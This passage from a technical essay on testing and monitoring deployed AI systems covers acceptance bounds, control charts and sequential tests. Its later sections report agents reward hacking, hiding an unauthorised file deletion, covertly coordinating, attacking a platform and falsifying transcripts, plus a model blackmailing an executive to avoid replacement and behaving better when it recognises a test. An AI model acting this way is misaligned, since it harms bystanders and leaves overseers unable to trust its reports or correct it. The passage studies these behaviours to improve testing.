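| CommonsenseQA, everyday reasoning | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14, classifying articles | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

Temperature can change whether the correct answer stays in the set. Suppose a question has two options, and the correct one scores one point lower than the other. Its probability is 38% at a temperature of 2 and 12% at 0.5, so a threshold of 20% keeps it in the set only at the higher temperature. The model's first choice is the same at both temperatures, so a test of its top answers would show no change.

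The effect was hard to predict, and Doula and Mühlhäuser have no theory that predicts which changes do damage. With precision fixed at four bits and results averaged over the four temperatures in use, the worst calibration on DBpedia-14 gave a rate of 89% for one model and 22% for another. Some mismatches made the sets more reliable than intended.

Calibrating on all 12 configurations and using the most cautious threshold restored the target in nearly every case, but it made the sets larger. This is the same idea as bounding each kind of demand separately, and it protects only against settings that the tester included.

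These are small models answering questions with fixed options, and a conformal threshold depends directly on the model's probabilities. An acceptance bound on failures in written answers may be less sensitive to the settings, but the tester would have to measure that.

### The same request in other words

Language models can also react strongly to changes that a person would hardly notice. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues reported in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* that changes to formatting alone, such as separators and spacing, moved the accuracy of Llama-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points. Levy and Perl cite a more recent example, in which models shifted between refusing and complying.

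Angell and colleagues measured the effect on rare harmful answers. They had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, without trying to get past a refusal, and estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each version by importance sampling. Rewording often changed the probability by several orders of magnitude. These are the results for one request, which asked how best to spread xenophobic attitudes:

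| Model | Original wording | Most harmful of the 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 1 in 1.1 million | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 in 7.7 million | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 in 5,000 | 45% |

Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates the effect somewhat, because some are high by chance. But ordinary sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates did produce harmful answers sooner.

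One bad wording can account for most of the average failure rate. If all 25 rewordings were equally common and the other 24 never led to a harmful answer, Phi-4's failure rate for this request would still be 0.76%, about 8,000 times the rate for the original wording. A tester who ran the original wording 10,000 times would probably see no failures and report an upper bound of 0.03%.

Spreading the same number of runs over many wordings solves most of this problem. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their 7,725 rewordings to predict the highest harm probability among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request had versions in both groups. The experiment therefore supports predictions about new wordings of requests already tested more strongly than predictions about new requests.

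### New versions and training towards the test

A model update can change the failure rate of every demand at once. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at identifying whether numbers were prime fell from 84% to 51% on a test set in which half the numbers were prime. An earlier draft, which used only primes, reported a fall from 97.6% to 2.4%.

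These results imply that the June version called almost every number composite. It would have scored nearly 100% on a test of only composites, and a tester might have concluded that the update was an improvement. A tester therefore has to compare versions on the mix of demands that occurs in use, or on each kind of demand separately.

Running both versions on the same demands is a good way to find out what changed, but it doesn't reduce the sample needed for acceptance. If the new version causes no new failures in $n$ demands, the tester can say with 95% confidence that new failures occur in fewer than about $3/n$ of demands. To bound the new version's whole failure rate, the tester must add this figure to the old version's bound. A fresh test of $n$ demands without failures bounds the whole rate at about $3/n$, a stronger result for the same number of runs.

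Developers can also create a shift by training a model on the kinds of cases in the test. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that such training raised the model's test score but did not improve its results in separate audits. Suppose a model fails on 10% of demands of every type, and the test covers one type that makes up 5% of use. If training removes every failure of that type and no others, the failure rate falls to zero on the test but only to 9.5% in use.

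Reweighting can't fix this if the test has no cases from the other 95%. The tester needs kinds of cases that the developer didn't train on.

### Which changes need a new test

| Change after the test | What the tester can do with the old result |
|---|---|
| A different mix of tested kinds of demand | Reweight it, or keep it if every kind passed separately |
| New wordings of tested demands | Keep it, if the test used varied wording from real messages |
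| A kind of demand that the test left out | Add its share of use to the bound, or test it |
| A setting tested separately | Use the result for that setting |
| An untested setting, model version or system prompt | Run a new test |
| New scoring rules | Judge the stored answers again |

Adding the share of demands of an untested kind to the failure bound works only when that share is small. If the upper bound on the failure rate for all other demands is 0.1%, the assistant could meet a 2.5% limit with up to 2.4% of its demands being of an untested kind, even if it failed on all of them. If the operator allows for a 1% share and the true share is 5%, the bound is wrong, so someone has to measure the share after release.

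Unlabelled prompts can show that the mix of prompts has changed, but they can't reveal a conditional shift, meaning a change in how often the same prompts get acceptable answers. If a company changes its refund policy, for example, customers may send the same questions as before while the assistant's old answers become wrong, and a check on the prompts would find no difference. Lou and Luo include a separate term for conditional shift in their bound and show that estimating it requires judged outcomes from use.

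This is one reason Zhao lists in advance the changes that require a new assessment. For a service with many kinds of customer, separate bounds for each kind are usually the best choice, because they remain valid when the mix of customers changes. They do not remain valid when someone deliberately searches for a wording that fails.

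## Monitoring after release

An acceptance test measures a system at one moment. Afterwards the customers, the retrieved documents, the model and the judge can change, and an operator can detect these changes only by judging new conversations. Drug makers deal with the same problem through continued process verification. They collect and analyse production data for as long as they make a product, to show that a validated process stays in control.

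### Beyond three good batches

Drug companies long treated a process as validated once it had produced three acceptable batches. That is weak evidence. By the binomial formula, three successes give a 95% upper bound of 63% on the share of bad batches, and a process that spoils one batch in five would pass about half the time.

FDA's *Process Validation* (2011), which replaced guidance from 1987, defines validation as collecting and evaluating data from the design of a process through to commercial production. It describes three stages:

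1. **Process design.** The manufacturer runs experiments to learn which materials and settings affect the product, and decides how to control them.
2. **Process qualification.** The manufacturer checks the plant and equipment, then makes commercial batches under normal conditions with the usual staff. A written protocol sets the tests, the sampling plan and the acceptance criteria in advance.
3. **Continued process verification.** The manufacturer keeps sampling during routine production and looks for unplanned departures from the design.

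An acceptance test for an AI system corresponds to process qualification. FDA doesn't require a specific number of batches for that stage, but asks for enough samples to give statistical confidence both within a batch and between batches. It also warns that qualification alone "may not lead to adequate assurance of quality" if the manufacturer doesn't understand what makes the process vary. Even a well-designed process will probably show kinds of variation in production that nobody saw during development.

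For continued verification, manufacturers sample incoming materials, partly made product and finished product. They sample at the level used in qualification until they can estimate the normal variation, then adjust the sampling level. Trained staff look for trends, and a statistician should preferably design the methods. Complaints, reports of side effects, failed tests and comments from production workers also count as evidence.

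In ISPE's *FDA's 2011 Process Validation Guidance* (2024), a team of practitioners reviews how companies applied these ideas, drawing on its members' experience rather than a survey. The team finds that continued verification is the most widely developed part of the approach, although many countries still expect three batches. Companies that tried to track every test result collected more data than they could manage, while those that had studied their process during design knew which measurements to follow. The team also finds that applying for a design space was difficult and didn't always bring the regulatory flexibility companies had hoped for.

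### Control limits and specification limits

Specification limits are based on what the product has to do, while control limits are based on how the process normally behaves. Suppose batches of a drug must contain between 90% and 110% of the labelled dose, and past batches averaged 100% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Control limits are commonly three standard deviations from the mean, according to SAS's *XCHART Statement*, so here they would be 94% and 106%. A batch at 107% meets the specification, but something has probably changed and the manufacturer should find out what.

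With a standard deviation of 5 points, the control limits are 85% and 115%, and the process could stay within them for years while about one batch in 22 missed the specification.

A capability index compares the two. For a mean $\bar{x}$, a standard deviation $s$ and specification limits $L$ and $U$, the usual index is

$$C_{pk} = \frac{\min(U-\bar{x},\ \bar{x}-L)}{3s}$$

The index is 1.67 for the process with a standard deviation of 2 and 0.67 for the one with a standard deviation of 5. It can be converted into a failure rate only if scores follow a bell curve, so it suits AI quality scores badly. If scores average 95 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 5 and the minimum is 80, the index is 1.0. On a bell curve, one conversation in 740 would score below 80. If the points lost follow an exponential distribution, as in the earlier example of a capped scale, one in 55 would score below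 80. Counting the conversations that score below 80 gives an estimate of the failure rate without assuming a bell curve.

Manufacturers also set alert limits, which call for a closer look, and action limits, which call for a response. FDA wants procedures that keep manufacturers from overreacting to single events or missing a real change. If an investigation leads to a process change, the manufacturer must first describe, justify and plan the change and get its quality unit's approval. If the change could affect the product, the manufacturer may have to return to design and qualification.

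### Three charts for the support assistant

For Zhao's billing assistant, the operator could sample 1,000 conversations at random each day and have them judged. The sample has to include conversations that nobody complained about, because many customers won't notice wrong billing advice. The judge should not be the model that runs the assistant, and should not be given the customer's rating. At five minutes per conversation, experts would need 83 hours to read each day's sample, so an automated judge has to read the conversations first, with the same expert checks as before release.

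The operator then needs separate charts for failures, for the mix of demands, and for the judge's agreement with people. To measure agreement, the judge regularly rescores a fixed set of conversations that experts have already labelled. Read together, the charts narrow down the cause:

| Failures | Mix of demands | Judge on the fixed set | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| More | Same | Same | The assistant changed, or the facts it relies on did |
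| More | Different | Same | Harder demands, if the rate for each kind is unchanged |
| More | Same | Stricter | The judge changed, and the assistant may be as good as before |
| Same | Same | More lenient | Real failures may be rising unnoticed |

The chart of demands also provides the weights to correct an acceptance bound when the mix of demands shifts. The fixed set can go out of date, for example when the company changes its refund policy, so experts have to relabel it from time to time.

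Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tested the fixed-set idea on a collection of assistant answers and a collection of summaries. Li built streams of 1,200 items from recorded scores and changed either the judge or the quality of the items after the first 300. In one experiment, the judge changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which mostly gave slightly higher scores. With 200 labelled items, one of them rescored after every five new items, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on the answers and in 50 of 60 on the summaries. With 50 labelled items, one rescored after every 20 new items, it detected the change in 4 of 60 runs on each collection.

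Li also gave the judge stricter instructions, which made the product look worse than it was. If the fixed set raised an alarm before the main monitor or within 300 items after it, the method attributed the problem to the judge. It did so correctly in 110 of 120 runs on the answers and in all 120 on the summaries. The fixed set has to reveal a changed judge about as fast as the main monitor reacts to the distorted scores. In a similar experiment with too few labelled items, most runs attributed the problem to the product, and an operator might have rolled back a version that was working well.

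### How long a doubled failure rate goes unnoticed

Suppose the assistant's serious-failure rate rises from 0.1% to 0.2% of conversations. Both rates are far below the 2.5% specification limit, so only a control limit can reveal the change. With 1,000 conversations reviewed a day, the average rises from one failure a day to two.

Daily counts of rare, independent failures follow the Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. At an average of one failure a day, the three-standard-deviation limit is 1 + 3 × 1 = 4, so the alarm goes off at five or more. While the failure rate stays at 0.1%, false alarms occur on 0.37% of days, or once in 273 days on average. If the rate doubles to 0.2%, the alarm goes off on 5.3% of days, so the operator notices the change after 19 days on average. One time in ten, this takes about six weeks or longer.

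This kind of chart, a Shewhart chart, judges each day separately. As NCSS's *C Charts* points out, it gives no sign of a trend until a single count crosses the limit. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses instead. With $x_t$ failures on day $t$, the operator could calculate

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + x_t - 1.5)$$

and raise an alarm when $S_t$ reaches 5. The 1.5 is halfway between the old and new averages, so the sum tends to fall at the old rate and rise at the new one. Counts of 3, 2, 1, 4 and 3 give sums of 1.5, 2, 1.5, 4 and 5.5. The alarm goes off on the fifth day, although no single day had five failures. False alarms are as rare as before, at one in about 274 days, but the average time to notice the doubling falls from 19 days to about nine. SAS recommends such charts for changes of half to two standard deviations, and this change is one.

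Reviewing more conversations helps even more. With 10,000 reviewed a day, the doubling raises the average daily count from 10 to 20. An alarm set at 20 in one day gives a false alarm about once every 290 days and detects the doubling in about two days.

All these figures assume that failures occur independently. Suppose the assistant averages half a failure on nine days out of ten, and 5.5 on the tenth, when a billing error brings in many similar complaints. The long-run average is still one a day, but a count of five or more now occurs about twice a month. The operator should therefore test the rule on past data from a quiet period and count the alarms before relying on it.

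### Tests that allow daily checks

Even at an average of one false alarm every 273 days, the chance of at least one in a year is 74%. Ordinary significance tests do much worse when repeated each time new data arrive. Li applied a common test at the 5% level to a moving window of the judge's scores on the fixed set, rechecking after every new score. The test raised an alarm in 75% of the streams of answers in which nothing had changed.

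An anytime-valid test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often someone checks. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) states the requirement formally. If $\tau$ is the time of the first alarm, then as long as the system behaves as assumed,

$$\Pr(\tau < \infty) \le \alpha$$

For the assistant, the operator can start with an evidence score of 1. Each day, the score gets multiplied by how much more likely that day's count is at two failures a day than at one. For $x$ failures, the Poisson formula gives a factor of

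$$\frac{2^x}{e}$$

A day without failures multiplies the score by 0.37, a day with two by 1.47 and a day with four by 5.9. If the true average is still one a day, the daily factor averages exactly 1, and the score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one pound and plays only fair games. The gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 pounds, so an alarm set at a score of 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever going off while the average is still one a day. The five counts in the earlier example take the score to 2.9, 4.3, 3.2, 18.8 and 55, so this alarm also goes off on the fifth day.

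If the test starts on the day the rate doubles, the score takes about nine days on average to reach 20. But the score tends to fall while nothing is wrong. After 100 ordinary days it would typically be around one 20-trillionth, and it would then take almost three months at the doubled rate to reach 20.

The operator can fix this by running a test for every possible starting day. For a year of monitoring, each of the 365 tests gets an equal share of the initial score, and the alarm goes off when the tests' total score reaches 20.

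| Rule | Chance of a false alarm within a year | Average time to notice the doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Five or more failures in a day | 74% | 19 days |
| Cumulative sum of 5 | 74% | 9 days |
| Evidence score, for any starting day | At most 5% | About three weeks |

The cumulative sum is the better choice if a false alarm takes only an afternoon to investigate, but the evidence score makes more sense if every alarm takes the service offline.

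Acceptance tests repeated after every update need a similar allowance. Dividing the 5% equally, as in the plan for ten attempts, works only if the operator knows how many updates there will be. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) also considers shrinking shares, whose total stays within 5% however many updates follow. The first update could get 2.5%, the second 1.25%, and so on. The smallest test for the 2.5% failure limit then grows from 146 conversations for the first update to 393 for the tenth.

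The guarantee also depends on the data meeting the test's assumptions. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, used an anytime-valid monitor on a system that corrected forecasts of quantities such as electricity use and traffic. The monitor's guarantee requires exchangeable data, meaning that the order of the observations carries no information. On artificial data of that kind, at most one run in 60 raised an alarm. On real data to which the researchers had added no errors, all 135 runs raised an alarm, compared with the roughly seven allowed by the guarantee.

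Some of those alarms may have reflected real changes, since the researchers did not assume the real data were stable. But in another experiment they fed the whole system artificial data with no change in it, and all 60 runs still raised an alarm. The system kept adjusting itself, which made the observations dependent. An AI service that learns from its conversations could have the same problem.

The automatic corrections triggered by the alarms also did damage. During a brief disturbance in the weather data, they made one forecasting model's error 12 times as large as without them. Han and Qu studied a single design, so the size of the effect may differ in others, but operators should test the response to an alarm as carefully as the alarm itself.

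### One kind of conversation at a time

An overall chart can hide a serious change that affects only a few customers. Suppose the assistant handles 20 equally common kinds of conversation, each with a 1% failure rate, and the rate for one kind rises to 10%. The average number of failures in 1,000 reviewed conversations rises only from 10 to 14.5. An alarm set at 20 or more failures would take about ten days to go off.

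With a separate chart for each kind, the average on the affected chart rises from half a failure a day to five. An alarm at five would catch the change in about two days. Across all 20 charts, there would be about one false alarm every 290 days, the same as on the overall chart. Li found the same effect when the quality of one kind of item fell in a way the cheap judge couldn't detect. Separate monitors detected the drop, but a pooled monitor with the same budget never did.

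The risk-rating tool in Pharmaceutical Online had the same problem, since the drug company found its errors at the packaging site only when it compared ratings by site. Counting the high ratings at each site could have prompted a check earlier. If other sites rated 10% of their deviations as high risk, 29 deviations in a row without a high rating would be less than 5% likely at a similar site. This alone wouldn't prove the tool wrong, since a packaging site may have fewer serious deviations, but it would be a reason to have an expert rate some of the deviations independently. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before the tool is used at any site missing from its training data.

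### How AI providers found their regressions

AI providers have published a few detailed accounts of updates that made their products worse. In each case, the update had gone through testing before release.

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the company had no release test for flattery and went ahead. The problem became clear after two days of early use and user feedback. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours.

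OpenAI believes that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped cause the flattery, because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Collecting ratings from more users would not have solved the problem, since satisfaction could have risen as the advice got worse. An independent judge could have caught it, but only if someone had thought to write a definition of harmful flattery for the judge to apply.

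Anthropic traced complaints about Claude Code, its programming agent, to three separate changes in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives their dates:

| Change | What revealed the problem | In effect for | Why testing hadn't prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | User feedback | 34 days | Tests showed a small loss of quality, which the company accepted for faster answers |
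| Earlier reasoning deleted on every turn | User reports | 15 days | The bug affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
| Instruction to write shorter answers | A broader set of evaluations, run after complaints | 4 days | The evaluations used before release showed no loss |

The deletion bug went undetected through code reviews by people and software, automated tests and use by staff. Two unrelated experiments inside the company also made it hard to reproduce. Separate charts for resumed and uninterrupted sessions might have revealed it sooner, but someone would have had to know that the difference mattered.

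The default reasoning level is a different case because the company had measured the loss of quality and considered it acceptable, but users disagreed. More samples before release would have made the measurement more precise but would not have shown how much loss users would tolerate.

One of the broader evaluations showed a 3% drop for the instruction to write shorter answers. Detecting a drop that small takes many tasks. If two versions run on different random tasks and their true success rates are 80% and 77%, a tester needs about 2,300 tasks per version for an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the 5% level. Running both versions on the same tasks can reduce that number.

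Because the changes affected different users at different times, the complaints looked like general, inconsistent decline. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) says users reported very different symptoms depending on when they used the product and which features they relied on. Anthropic says the early reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Complaints have no clear denominator, so a company can't easily tell whether an increase means more failures, more users or more attention. Judging a random sample of sessions each month would have given a failure rate to compare with the previous month's.

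The changes affected Claude Code and related products but not Anthropic's interface for outside developers. A tester who sent prompts to the model through that interface would have found nothing wrong. To catch such a change, the operator has to monitor the product that customers use.

Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and has more of its staff use the public version. It also plans waiting periods and gradual releases for changes that might reduce quality. These accounts come from the companies themselves and cover problems large enough to attract public complaint, so they can't show how many regressions go unnoticed.

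### What use reveals, and how late

Once a service is in use, an operator can measure what they could only assume before release, including the real mix of demands, requests that nobody thought to test, and the effects of updates, server load and outdated documents. Evidence also accumulates over time. If reviewers check 1,000 conversations a day for 30 days and find no serious failures, the 95% upper bound on the assistant's failure rate over that period is 0.01%. This bound requires no assumption about the operational profile, because the conversations came from actual use. It applies to the versions and customers of that month.

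But the delay exposes customers to more failures. If the assistant handles a million conversations a day, a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% causes 1,000 extra failures a day. The operator notices after about 9,400 extra failures with the cumulative sum, and after 19,000 with the daily limit.

A gradual release reduces the number of extra failures without slowing detection, because detection speed depends on how many conversations the operator reviews, not how many the service handles. Suppose the new version first goes to a random 1% of customers, who have 10,000 conversations a day, and the operator reviews 1,000 of those. The cumulative sum still takes about nine days to detect the increase, but only about 94 extra failures occur in that time. The operator still has to measure the right thing during the trial. OpenAI also tried its update on a small group first and missed the problem.

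Random review is nearly useless for finding very rare failures. If one conversation in a million ends in disaster, a service with a million conversations a day has about one disaster a day. Reviewing 1,000 random conversations a day would take nearly three years on average to find a disaster, by which time about 1,000 would have happened. News or complaints would reveal a public disaster sooner, and automated checks on every conversation could find others, but only after the harm had occurred. Monitoring works when the operator can undo or tolerate the early failures, as with a wrong bill that the company can correct, but it can't protect the first person whose data the assistant publishes.

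For this reason, drug makers don't rely on monitoring alone. FDA expects them to finish qualification before they sell any batches, except in rare cases such as a shortage of a medically necessary drug. Even in routine production, a batch has to meet its specifications before it leaves the factory. An AI system's answer normally reaches the customer at once, but an operator can add a similar check for actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting an account, by requiring a person or a separate program to approve each one first.

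## Safety-critical behaviour and the limits of bounds

A tester can calculate an acceptance bound correctly and still draw a false conclusion from it. The calculation assumes that demands arrive at random from the operational profile, that their outcomes are independent, and that the system behaves in the test as it does in use. It also counts every failure as equally bad. These assumptions are reasonable for billing advice to ordinary customers, but they often don't hold for safety-critical behaviour, where a single failure can cause severe or irreversible harm.

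### When someone chooses the input

A failure rate weights each demand by how often it occurs, but an attacker needs only one that fails. A skilled attacker's chance of success therefore approaches the failure rate of the worst demand.

Suppose one wording in 10,000 always makes the billing assistant disclose another customer's data. The assistant has a 74% chance of completing 2,995 random conversations without a failure, and the tester can then report an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. That bound is correct, but an attacker who knows the wording can trigger the disclosure every time.

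Roy, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Search Shows That Random-Device Testing Underestimates Worst-Case Error*, measured a gap of this kind in a simulation. They studied neural operators (networks that learn to solve physics problems such as fluid flow) running partly on optical hardware. Each device has 32 properties, such as the alignment of its lenses, that can vary within a tolerance. For each of 120 trained models, the team drew 1,000 devices at random and used search algorithms to look for a device with a large error. For every model, the search found a device whose error was 1.06 to 2.71 times the largest error among the random devices.

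The search tried about 16 times as many devices as random sampling, but this doesn't explain the gap. When the team gave random sampling the same budget on 24 of the models, the device the search found still had at least 1.21 times the error of the one random sampling found.

The binomial bound remains correct in this experiment. None of the 1,000 random devices was as bad as the one found by search, so the chance of drawing such a device at random is at most 0.37%. But that figure doesn't measure how large the error is. In 11 heat-exchanger models, no random device had an error above 1% in average pressure, but the device found by search did. A pass criterion based on those random devices would have accepted all 11 models.

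Extrapolating from the random results didn't help either. Roy and colleagues fitted a curve to the largest random errors, and on two of the four tasks the curve ended below an error the search had found. Jones and colleagues' forecasts of rare harmful answers also extend a line from the most extreme test results, so they could miss the worst inputs in the same way.

Roy and colleagues searched over device settings rather than inputs, and they built no hardware. Manufacturers don't deliberately choose the worst possible device, so random sampling may suit manufacturing well. For inputs, the team cites earlier work on models of nuclear cooling systems, in which a search found changes to a few input values that raised the error from about 1.5% to between 37% and 63%.

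People can search for failures in language models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, includes contests in which participants try to break models' safeguards. In one set of results for 26 models, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. Only about a quarter of the participants succeeded at all, and they averaged 133 successes each. The 2.8% rate therefore doesn't describe the typical participant, who never succeeded, or the skilled ones.

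A tester can still set a bound for attacks by counting one attacker's week with the system as a single demand. If 59 randomly chosen professional attackers each get a week and none succeeds, the tester can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of such attackers would succeed in a week. This is a modest claim for a lot of work, and it stops applying when attackers get better tools or when one of them publishes a working method that others can use.

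### Cheating rates in chosen scenarios

Test designers choose inputs too, usually to provoke a failure. Gray Swan tests agents for reward hacking, which means cheating to pass an automated check without doing the task properly, in 25 scenarios across 11 software environments. In one scenario, described by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this.

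The published rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. It was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Differences this large are useful to a buyer choosing a model. But the buyer can't read 0.8% as the share of real tasks on which Astra will cheat, because the average weights all scenarios equally and real work has a different mix.

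Suppose an agent cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. Its average cheating rate across the 25 scenarios is 0.8%. An operator whose tasks never resemble the first scenario would see no cheating, while one whose tasks resemble it half the time would see a rate of 10%. Running each scenario more times wouldn't show which rate a particular operator should expect. If an agent didn't cheat in any of 25 randomly chosen scenarios, it could still cheat in up to 11% of scenarios, at 95% confidence.

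The rate also depends on the instructions and definitions used. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited each of the 1,518 runs. With the basic instructions, 37.1% of successful runs involved cheating, such as looking up the published solution. One earlier audit had found cheating in 0.3% of all logs, and another had found it in 3.4% of successful runs.

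Part of the difference from the 0.3% comes from the denominator. The models passed 41.5% of runs and solved the task honestly in 26.1%, so they passed by cheating in 15.4% of all runs, or 37.1% of the passes. When Kouremetis listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the average rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but the rate rose for four models. An operator who adds such a warning after the acceptance test therefore can't assume it makes the system safer.

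### Agents that copy each other

The agents in these tests worked alone. When agents share work, one agent's cheating can cause others to cheat, in the same way that a mistake in one turn of a conversation can cause more mistakes later. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models:

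| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| A teammate's cheat that had been accepted | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat on an earlier problem, then a new problem | 70% |
| No submissions on an earlier problem, then a new problem | 32% |
| A cheating neighbour, in a network of 256 agents | 44% |
| No cheating neighbour, in the same networks | 2% |

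The experiments that controlled what each agent saw make copying a better explanation for the gap between 44% and 2% than circumstances that neighbours share, though those might account for part of it. The dependence between agents probably carries over to ordinary work, but the percentages don't, because Vaid's tasks made cheating easy.

Suppose a tester measures the 2% and the operator's limit is 5%. If a share $s$ of agents has a cheating neighbour, the overall rate is

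$$2\% + 42\% \times s$$

which exceeds the limit once $s$ is above about 7%. The tester can't treat $s$ as a fixed feature of the operational profile, because every agent that cheats exposes more agents.

How far cheating spreads depends on how the agents are connected. If each cheating agent exposes two new agents and 44% of those copy it, each leads to 0.88 more and an outbreak ends after about eight agents, on average. If each exposes three new agents, it leads to 1.32 more on average, and the outbreak can spread to much of the network. Testing agents individually would give the same result for both networks.

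This also changes what counts as a sample. If a tester runs one team of 256 connected agents and sees no cheating, the binomial formula gives an upper bound of 1.2% on the cheating rate per agent. But if one cheat can set off many others, the team is closer to a single observation, and one clean team shows almost nothing about how often outbreaks occur. To show that fewer than 5% of teams have an outbreak, the tester needs 59 clean teams, which is 15,104 agents in total.

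A tester might respond by keeping the agents apart, but OpenAI's attempt to do so failed in July 2026. The company had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of the safety group Redwood Research investigated the incident. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that agents noticed traces of one another in a shared store of software packages and turned it into a message board. About 1,200 agents used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked.

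If OpenAI had run 35,000 agents, those 700 would be 2% of the total, but that percentage would be a poor forecast for any other run. There might have been no attack without the message board, and of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, over 90% joined it.

Task scores were not independent either. Some agents ran experiments to help the others, even though doing so was likely to make them fail their own tasks. Agents also worked on falsifying their transcripts, so that the command shown was not the one that ran. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. A judge reading only the transcript, however accurate, would have missed those actions.

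The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information, and they reconstructed many of the counts with automated classifiers. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but isolation certainly failed.

### When a model recognises the test

The agents in the ExploitGym runs tried to work out how they would be scored. A model that detects a test may also behave better in it than in real use, and reweighting the demands can't correct for that difference.

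In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 manage the email of a fictional company, where it learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. They told the model to first consider whether the situation was real or a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of the runs where it said it was being tested.

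The comparison doesn't prove that recognition caused the difference, because the model's own statements sorted the runs into groups. Whatever led the model to call the situation real may also have made blackmail more likely. It was also an extreme scenario and a model that newer ones have since replaced. If the difference is causal, though, it has a simple consequence for testing. Let $r$ be the share of tests that the model recognises. The measured rate is

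$$6.5\% \times r + 55.1\% \times (1-r)$$

| Share of tests recognised | Measured rate | Rate in real situations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 55.1% |
| 50% | 30.8% | 55.1% |
| 90% | 11.4% | 55.1% |
| All | 6.5% | 55.1% |

The last column assumes that the model never mistakes a real situation for a test. A larger sample only makes the measured rate more precise. Suppose the billing assistant fails in 0.1% of conversations that it recognises as tests and in 5% of real ones. If it recognises every test, it has an 89% chance of passing the 119-conversation plan. An assistant that failed in 5% of both test and real conversations would have a 0.2% chance of passing.

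The evidence from 2026 is less precise, but it concerns much more capable models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions that went beyond the scope of the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

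Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was improved training or the models' awareness of being evaluated. A failure count can't settle the question, because either cause would lead to fewer failures in the test. Even if a newer model had completed 43 runs without a violation, the 6.7% upper bound on its failure rate would apply only to situations that it regards the same way as the test.

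When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 in March, its main disagreement was that the model's awareness of being evaluated might have weakened the alignment assessment. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledged that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) adds that it is hard to tell whether companies have merely trained models to game the published alignment benchmarks.

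Judging a random sample of real conversations avoids much of the problem, since those are the situations of interest. This works for billing advice, but not for behaviour where even one occurrence would be unacceptable.

### One failure that outweighs the rest

A failure rate counts failures but doesn't measure the harm they do. If failures of kind $k$ have probability $p_k$ and cost $c_k$, the expected loss per demand is

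$$\sum_k p_k\,c_k$$

Suppose two assistants each fail in 1% of conversations, and an ordinary failure costs $10. The first has only ordinary failures, so its expected loss is 10 cents per conversation. The second is the same except that one conversation in 100,000 causes a loss of $10 million, so its expected loss is about $100, a thousand times as much. A test of 10,000 conversations would miss the $10 million failure 90% of the time, and the two assistants would then look equally good.

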